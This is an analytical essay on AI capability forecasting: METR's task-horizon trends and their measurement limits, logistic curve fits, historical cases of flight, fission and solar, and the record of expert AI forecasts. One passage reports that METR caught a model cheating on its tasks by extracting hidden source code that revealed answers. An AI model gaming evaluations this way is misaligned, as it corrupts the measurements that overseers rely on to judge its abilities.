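In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on its enlarged task set. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones made the trend steeper, although the models themselves hadn't changed. In March, METR corrected a mistake in a statistical setting that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

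The doubling time depends heavily on the year in which the trend line starts. In the January figures, it was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the older task set to estimate a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

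### Where the measurements run out

METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. In February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The longest tasks also have the least reliable human times. In a discussion of *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from early 2026, a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about five of the thirty longest tasks had times from people who had done them; the rest were estimates.

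Cheating by models makes the measurements even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon, or the length of tasks that models can complete, was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

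The doubling time is probably more reliable than the horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

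### A bend in June 2025?

METR considered a logistic curve in its original paper and put the midpoint far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025. After that date, the horizon on their curve still rises, but by less each month.

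Ge and colleagues got a different answer from METR partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so a 50% error for GPT-2 counts as much as a 50% error for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. GPT-2's horizon was only about two seconds, so errors there could barely affect the fit, and the latest models largely determined the curve's shape. Their curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair because only their curve was fitted to minimise this error.

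Their more interesting model gives a reason for the growth to stop:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning at length, and "reasoning" is what it gains from training to work through problems step by step. OpenAI introduced this training with its o1 models in 2024. Each ability follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fit puts the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. Progress could have looked like one continuous exponential because reasoning took off as base ability levelled off. Under this fit, progress stays close to METR's trend until early July 2026 and then flattens, unless researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

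Other technologies have grown this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to build a successor. A curve fitted to the speeds of propeller planes couldn't have shown that jets were coming, or that new generations of engine would eventually stop replacing old ones.

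Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints, each representing one technology, grows exponentially at first, slows as one technology after another levels off, and stops growing after the last. If the set of technologies is fixed, the growth rate can only fall. METR's doubling time has become shorter, so if progress does come from multiplying technologies in this way, new ones must have been arriving.

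### What the newer models did

Ge and colleagues wanted people to check which forecasting models did better as more data came in, and there is now enough data to try. Their simple curve is logistic, so it reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. In August 2025, two months after that midpoint, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the task set they used, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task set in December, two months before the paper's date, but the paper's data stopped just short of that result.

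The model with reasoning has a higher ceiling, at about 15 hours. It would have been at about seven hours in early July 2026. By then reasoning would have been about halfway to its ceiling and base ability probably most of the way, so the total could grow to only slightly more than twice that level. The next table compares these limits with exponentials that start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Curve fitted to models released by the end of 2025 | Horizon it implies for September 2026 |
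|---|---|
| Simple logistic curve, Ge and colleagues | under 5 hours |
| Base and reasoning, Ge and colleagues | under 15 hours |
| Exponential since 2019, doubling every 196 days | about 14 hours |
| Exponential since 2023, doubling every 131 days | about 24 hours |
| Exponential since 2024, doubling every 89 days | about 48 hours |
| **Reported for GPT-6 Astra** | **about 40 hours** |

The two logistic limits are based on METR's older task set. Switching to the newer set raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and raising the limits by the same proportion gives 7 and 23 hours. The 40-hour figure is second-hand, rounded and from a third task set, so the comparison is rough, but both curves look much too low.

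The exponential curve fitted to the longest record also gave a forecast that was too low, by a factor of nearly three, while the best forecast used only the last two years of data. Understanding AI made a similar error in spring 2026, when it assumed a doubling time of six or seven months and predicted that models would manage week-long tasks in 2027.

Ge and colleagues' explanation can now be checked against the perplexity of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI published in November. Perplexity here measures how well a model predicts text before any training in reasoning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. This fits Ge and colleagues' account of the past well. But perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3,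 so base ability had not reached its ceiling. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI and computing power, worries that this pattern is an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little text.

METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete don't establish that growth is exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to the data from early 2026, and all four fitted about equally well. The plain exponential reached month-long tasks in September 2028, an accelerating curve reached them in November 2027, and a curve with a ceiling almost never reached them. Results from newer AI models have ruled out some low ceilings, but a ceiling of several hundred hours would still be hard to detect.

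### A trend in which tasks?

A curve can also keep rising while the work people care about improves more slowly. Computers could mark METR's earlier tasks automatically, but the November update added some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on those. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

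OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at its own researchers' tasks.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these figures, using the middle length of each group, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. Growth on real research work was not much slower than on METR's tests, but the October horizon was still just over a twentieth of a working week. Researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

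Reliability seems to have improved less. The same calculation for an 80% success rate gives a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although this means extrapolating far below the shortest tasks in the data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A manager who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time may have noticed little change that year, even though the headline trend was steeper than ever.

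Some trends measure capability even less directly. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of logistic curves to the number of well-known AI systems since the 1950s and checked the result against counts of research papers. They concluded that the current wave of AI grew fastest around 2024. But researchers could publish fewer papers while each new model improved by more than the last, so their result is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do.

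### Solar power and the opposite mistake

Forecasters can also expect a slowdown that doesn't come. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels. The International Energy Agency's main scenario at the time showed the total growing to a little over 200 gigawatts by 2030, but it passed that level by 2016. The agency raised its figures in later editions but often still showed yearly installations staying roughly level, while actual installations kept rising. The agency says its scenarios show where particular policies would lead and are not forecasts, though many readers used them as forecasts.

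Cost projections were wrong in the same direction. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The actual rate was about 15%. At the average projected rate, costs would have fallen by 23% over the ten years, but they fell by about 80%.

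Extending the trend would have done much better. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for predicting costs on 62 technologies, using only the data available before each forecast. The best was Wright's law, under which every doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. A version of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, was nearly as good. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, with the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost rising by about 0.025 for each extra year. These results may make trend methods look somewhat more accurate than they are, because a technology that failed early wouldn't have left a cost record to test.

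### When a trend deserves trust

Solar power in 2009 was a good candidate for extrapolation. Its costs had been falling for more than thirty years, and there was a known reason for them to keep falling, since manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more. Solar panels also supplied only about 0.1% of the world's electricity. Even if solar could never supply more than 10%, it had reached only 1% of that ceiling, and by the logistic formula it should have been only 1% below the exponential curve it would have followed with no ceiling.

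AI has a shorter record. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has doubled about 16 times, from two seconds for GPT-2 to a working week. But this took only seven years, and METR has changed its task set twice. Forecasters know some of what drives the growth, such as more computing power and better training methods, but the mix keeps changing. Reasoning accounted for much of the growth from 2024, and AI's own contribution to research may now matter more.

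In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), researchers think about 80% of the speed-up could be due to greater use of AI in research. If so, projections based on the old trend will be too low for as long as AI keeps speeding up research. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

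AI may also be closer to a financial limit than solar was. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train the leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Ten more doublings would take five years or less and multiply that computing power by about 1,000. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, training a leading model would then cost about 200 times as much. Companies could avoid some of that cost by using computing power more efficiently, perhaps with AI's help, but spending can't keep growing at that rate for long.

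The recent trend is therefore a better guide to the next year or so than a guessed ceiling, at least for tasks that a computer can check. Forecasts for 2030 are much less reliable. O'Neill and colleagues extend the seven-month doubling to that year and get models 200 times as capable as GPT-5, though they caution that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. Models will reach that level around the end of 2027 if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, but they will never reach it if the horizon has a ceiling of a few hundred hours.

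## Who saw flight and nuclear energy coming?

Nobody could have forecast powered flight in 1901, or nuclear energy in 1933, by extending a trend, because each depended on something nobody had yet done. Yudkowsky uses both cases to argue that the people closest to a breakthrough are nearly as surprised by it as everyone else, and popular histories often add that outsiders couldn't have known. Both claims can be checked against letters, notebooks and newspapers that survive from the two periods.

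Knowledge of a new technology can stay with a few people for four different reasons:

- few people have seen it;
- the people who have it keep it secret;
- others hear about it and don't believe it;
- even the people who know most can't yet tell whether it will work.

### What Wilbur Wright doubted

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, took their second glider to the North Carolina coast in the summer of 1901. It lifted less than the published tables of air pressure implied, and when they twisted the wings to raise one side, that side sometimes dropped. Discouraged, Wilbur told his brother that man wouldn't fly for fifty years. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes his own 1908 account of the remark. In another version of the story he said a thousand years, and neither number came from a calculation.

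The engineer Octave Chanute urged the brothers to continue. That autumn they tested small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and found that some of the published figures were wrong. In 1902 they made about a thousand glides in a machine they could steer. On 14 December 1903, after their first attempt with an engine ended in a stall, Wilbur wrote home that there was no longer any question of final success, and three days later they flew.

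That autumn, an editorial writer at the *New York Times* had suggested that a working flying machine might take "from one million to 10 million years". Wilbur had voiced his famous doubt two years earlier and had since dropped it.

### Five witnesses and a beekeeper

Five people besides the Wright brothers watched the flights of 17 December 1903, the longest lasting 59 seconds. In 1904 the brothers moved to a cow pasture near Dayton and invited reporters. The engine ran badly, the reporters went home, and few came back. The first full eyewitness report of a circling flight appeared in January 1905 in a magazine for beekeepers, whose publisher, Amos Root, had gone to see for himself.

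By October 1905 the Wright brothers had what American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* calls the first practical powered aeroplane, which could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour. Its longest flight covered about 39 kilometres. They stopped flying until 1908 because they had no patent yet and feared that rivals would copy the machine. They wanted a buyer to sign a contract before seeing it.

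Late in 1905, the Wright brothers offered the French government a contract for a million francs, payable only after one of their machines had flown fifty kilometres within an hour in front of officials. The offer is preserved with Wilbur Wright's letters to Chanute. An official who thought the brothers were lying could have signed and lost almost nothing, but he would have had to admit to his superiors that he took flying machines seriously. When Wilbur gave the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), Chanute introduced him by saying that engineers had until recently "fought shy" of the whole subject.

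Other people's failures also counted against the Wrights. In 1903 the American scientist Samuel Langley's government-funded aeroplane crashed into the Potomac twice. Wright (1908), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, complained that the real difficulty had been convincing army officials that any aeroplane could be practical. He thought French experimenters' troubles had hurt the brothers more than French successes had, because the troubles made officials doubt all aeroplanes.

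Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016) takes its title from a sceptical article that *Scientific American* published in January 1906. The magazine reasoned that if the Wright brothers had really made the flights attributed to them, some enterprising American reporter would have found and published the story. That argument is reasonable when reporters are looking, but here each editor took the other editors' silence as evidence that the flights hadn't happened, much as the people in Latané and Darley's smoky room took one another's calm as evidence that there was no danger.

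The story was easy to check. The Wrights had published the names of 17 witnesses. *Scientific American* wrote to them, and by April it had accepted the claims. Frank Lahm, an American balloonist in Paris, had been even quicker. He read about the flights in a French newspaper at the end of November 1905 and cabled a relative in Ohio, who went to Dayton, talked to people there and confirmed the story within weeks.

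Opinion in France was divided. Historic Wings describes the French as believing the Wrights' claims and wanting a demonstration, which was true of Lahm and a few others. Ernest Archdeacon, a wealthy patron of French aviation, publicly disparaged the Wrights at a club dinner in November 1907. Chanute (1908), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, called him a "lightweight" but thought his remarks had influence. Two months after that dinner, Henri Farman won a prize for the first officially observed circular flight of more than a kilometre, although the Wrights had flown nearly forty times as far 27 months earlier.

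People stopped doubting the Wright brothers once they could watch them fly. Reporters saw some of their practice flights in May 1908, and Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans on 8 August, four years and eight months after the first flight. People then began to expect too much of the brothers. In a letter quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird*, Wilbur told Orville that the world was now "ready to believe that we can do everything".

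Wilbur underestimated his rivals as well as himself. He predicted that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He stood by this in another letter to Chanute, pointing out that Archdeacon and others had promised two years earlier to surpass the Wrights within three months. Archdeacon was badly wrong, but Wilbur's prediction was little better. Farman flew from one town to another in October 1908, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel the following July. Wilbur could have replied that these men hadn't worked independently, since Chanute had described the Wright gliders to French enthusiasts in 1903.

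### Moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Retellings often leave out the qualification, but *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery of fission, shows that it mattered.

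Rutherford had machines that fired protons at light atoms. According to figures he gave in 1936, splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts, but only one proton in a hundred million hit its target. With protons of one million electron volts, the experimenter therefore put in about six million times as much energy as came out. Better aim could not close that gap, so Rutherford was right about the only method anyone had.

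Rutherford was less certain than the word "moonshine" suggests. Around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's defence committee that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons, which a nucleus does not repel because they have no charge, opened "new possibilities" if somebody could produce them in quantity using little energy. Other eminent physicists disagreed with one another in public. The Russian theorist Lev Landau said in 1934 that if anyone found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal of harnessing nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

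Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, read Rutherford's remark in London and was annoyed by it. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction that month while crossing Southampton Row. If one neutron could make an atom release two, those two could make other atoms release four, and the number would keep doubling.

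Szilard didn't know of any element that would do this. He hoped first that beryllium would work and then that indium would, but neither did. He applied for patents from 1934 and assigned the one on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw that patent.

That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were completing a paper on a result they could hardly believe. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. The uranium nucleus had split in two. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had also bombarded uranium in 1934, but thought they were making elements heavier than uranium.

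Badash and colleagues say nuclear fission surprised scientists because none of them was prepared to believe an atom could break into large pieces, but the chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the uranium in Fermi's experiments might have broken into several large fragments. Physicists ignored her, and she didn't test the idea. Most physicists failed to foresee fission because they were really uncertain, but they dismissed Noddack's suggestion because they didn't believe it.

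### Fermi's ten per cent

By early 1939 Fermi and Szilard were both in New York. Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions in case Germany built a bomb, and asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi so. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if people may die of it.

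The online supplement goes directly from the story of 1933 to this exchange and has Rabi ask Fermi whether chain reactions were "the real deal". In Szilard's account, the first message was a plea for secrecy, so "Nuts!" was at least partly a response to that plea. Yudkowsky's 2017 version, that Fermi was 90% confident a chain reaction was impossible, matches the number. Yudkowsky also recalled that Fermi later estimated fifty years, but had lost the source.

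All of this depends on what Szilard remembered long afterwards, and his account makes him look good. But a notebook from the time shows that other physicists saw the possibility at once. On the night of 25 January 1939, after his team at Columbia University had confirmed fission, John Dunning wrote "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he noted that if fission released neutrons, the reaction might sustain itself.

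Fermi had thought of that too and was setting up an experiment to test it. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's experiment confirmed the result, ending his doubt about the neutrons after about a month.

Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, so at least 40% of them must split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction. In ordinary uranium mixed with water, too many were absorbed before they could. In July, Szilard concluded from his calculations that graphite was more promising than water. Fermi thought graphite would work only if it absorbed remarkably few neutrons, and he spent the summer studying cosmic rays instead.

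Szilard thought he and Fermi disagreed about what it meant to be careful. For Fermi it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while for Szilard it meant assuming there would be one and taking precautions. They had nearly the same evidence, so an outsider would have got a different answer depending on which of them he asked.

### A secret that began in the newspapers

Szilard persuaded Fermi and several others to delay publication, and he had written to Frédéric Joliot in Paris asking him to do the same. Joliot's team published anyway, on 18 March 1939. Szilard still wanted to wait, but the head of physics at Columbia decided to publish, partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results from Szilard, who had told him in confidence.

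A second paper from Paris, published on 22 April, reported how many neutrons each fission released. On 24 April, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. Within a week, British ministers were trying to secure Belgian uranium and German officials had decided to collect their country's stocks.

Newspaper readers learned about fission in January 1939, when the Washington *Evening Star* put it on the front page, and by spring the papers were discussing bombs. The headline on one report of a physicists' meeting in April was about whether experiments would "blow up 2 miles of the landscape". A *New York Times* writer said a tiny amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would blow a hole a hundred miles wide. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate layman in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. Journalists were already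 explaining chain reactions to the public that year, so TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first* can't be right that perhaps a dozen people, possibly several dozen, knew what a chain reaction was in December 1942.

These readers couldn't tell whether anyone would build a bomb soon, and neither could physicists. Bohr said in April 1939 that it would "take the entire efforts of a country". He meant that it wouldn't happen, but he had described the work that followed fairly accurately. Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August. It warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but added that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane. Roosevelt received the letter in October and appointed a committee.

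In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium-235, where others had assumed tons. The estimate changed minds, and their memorandum led Britain to set up a secret committee known as MAUD. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and that material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943, a date that proved about a year and a half too early.

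From the middle of 1940, American physicists also stopped publishing on fission to keep their work secret. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for reactions to his own work and noticed that the well-known physicists were no longer publishing. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. Flyorov was right to treat the silence as a sign of secret work because he knew who ought to have been publishing, whereas *Scientific American* had taken silence about the Wrights as a sign that nothing had happened.

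On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium under a Chicago stadium. The number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down. Hess (2012) writes in *First-hand recollections of the first self-sustaining chain reaction* that scientists hadn't been entirely sure they could do it safely. But they had built dozens of smaller piles first, and Fermi had calculated beforehand which layer of graphite would be enough to sustain the reaction.

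### Were insiders as surprised as everyone else?

The table gives the main reason in each period why so few people knew, and what could have informed somebody outside the work.

| Period | Why so few knew | What could have informed an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1901 | Real uncertainty | Nothing yet |
| December 1903 | Few witnesses | One of the five people who were there |
| 1904 and 1905 | Few witnesses, then disbelief | A visit to the field near Dayton |
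| 1906 to spring 1908 | Secrecy and disbelief | A letter to the named witnesses |
| 1933 to 1938 | Real uncertainty | Nothing. Even Szilard's secret patent didn't identify a workable element |
| 1939 to mid-1940 | Real uncertainty about whether and when | A newspaper, for the possibility only |
| Mid-1940 to August 1945 | Secrecy | For a specialist, gaps in the journals |

Yudkowsky's claim about insiders holds two or three years before each breakthrough, when Wilbur Wright (in 1901) and Fermi (in early 1939) doubted what they later achieved. The claim doesn't hold for the final year, and Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi could see how to build the pile three months beforehand. Both men changed their minds because of tests that they or their colleagues ran, which outsiders usually heard about late or not at all. The discovery of fission supports Yudkowsky's claim better, because even weeks beforehand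 almost no expert expected it.

For the most part, outsiders could have known about flight after 1904. Lahm found out by the end of 1905 by sending a cable. In 1939, outsiders could learn that a nuclear bomb was possible, but not whether one was coming, and they had to separate sober reports from claims about hundred-mile craters. From 1940, secrecy kept them from learning much more.

Disbelief was therefore the easiest of the four to overcome, since anyone could write to a witness, while only an experiment could resolve real uncertainty.

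### The forecasts nobody retells

People remember these two cases because the technology arrived, which makes the doubters look worse than they were. If an expert gives each of twenty hoped-for inventions a 10% chance and his estimates are accurate, about two will still arrive. Later writers will quote him on those two and leave out the eighteen that didn't. Fermi's 10% estimate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that he judged badly.

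The same selection makes the people who were hopeful look better than they should. Szilard's idea became famous because fission was discovered. If there had been no candidate element left after indium, he would be one of many inventors with an abandoned patent.

By contrast, experts were too optimistic about fusion power, which comes from joining light nuclei, as the sun does. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In January 1958 Sir John Cockcroft, who had split the lithium nucleus in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, announced results from a British machine called ZETA. He said he was 90% certain that its neutrons came from fusion, but they did not, and his team withdrew the claim within months.

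In 1975, when Bhabha's two decades ended, no experiment was close to releasing more energy than it used. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from fusion fuel than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though far less than the lasers drew from the grid. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity commercially.

Cockcroft and Fermi both knew as much about nuclear reactions as almost anyone alive, yet Cockcroft was too confident and Fermi perhaps too doubtful. It would be easy to find more examples of either kind. To find out how far to trust insiders, researchers would have to check all the forecasts that insiders wrote down before anyone knew the outcome.

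## How reliable are warnings from AI experts and insiders?

Several groups have collected such forecasts about AI since 2021, and enough of them can now be checked to show a pattern. People have mostly underestimated how well models would score on tests, but they have often predicted too early a date for AI to take over a particular kind of work.

### Test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best scores on several AI tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his research group had compiled, on which the record was then 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters predicted that the best scores in June 2022 would be 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 68%, which the forecasters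 had thought very unlikely (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

A single model, Minerva, raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50%, and its result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters also underestimated the trend, expecting 21% by June 2023, when the record was actually 69.6%. They overestimated progress on only one of the four tests, which measured whether a model could recognise pictures altered to fool it.

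Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse. He changed his mind a year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), because researchers who made formal predictions in another tournament seemed to be doing better than general forecasters. He had based his earlier view on hallway conversations, where being wrong has no consequences.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament in 2022 with 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting on many kinds of questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. For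 example, the median expert expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million.

The institute now also surveys a regular panel. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The best model had solved none when the paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of that report pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but the sample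 is too small to show by how much.

The panel also forecast METR's task horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

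The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's old long-run pace. At four months per doubling, which is nearer the recent pace, the forecast would have been more than six hours. The median expert also didn't expect models to reach eight hours until 2030, although they would get there in 2027 even at the old pace. Experts seem to have either expected a slowdown or relied on a trend that was already out of date.

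### Jobs, cars and code

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals were short of radiologists and offered a record number of training places. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI did get good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and somebody has to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

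People who built self-driving cars made the same kind of mistake about their own product. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his eleven-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither prediction came true. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, but in only a few cities.

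Some forecasts are worded so loosely that forecasters can still defend them after they fail. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That had plainly not happened across programming as a whole by September, but Amodei later said it had come true for many teams at Anthropic.

The median date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has also moved later. It was around 2027 during 2025, but Metaculus listed it as August 2028 in late July 2026. Some of this shift is automatic, because someone who always expects to wait two more years will name a later date each time he is asked. The question also requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, do well on a school maths exam, resolve ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old Atari game from a limited amount of play. No company has much reason to build a system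 that does all four, so the later date is weak evidence about whether AI progress has slowed.

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where things would stand at the end of the year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. The survey covered both tests and the world, so the two kinds of forecast can be compared directly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

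| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

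These people were unusually alarmed. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their forecasts of test scores were mostly accurate. Their revenue forecasts were too low, so real-world effects don't always arrive later than insiders expect. They also expected the public to be about three times as worried as it was.

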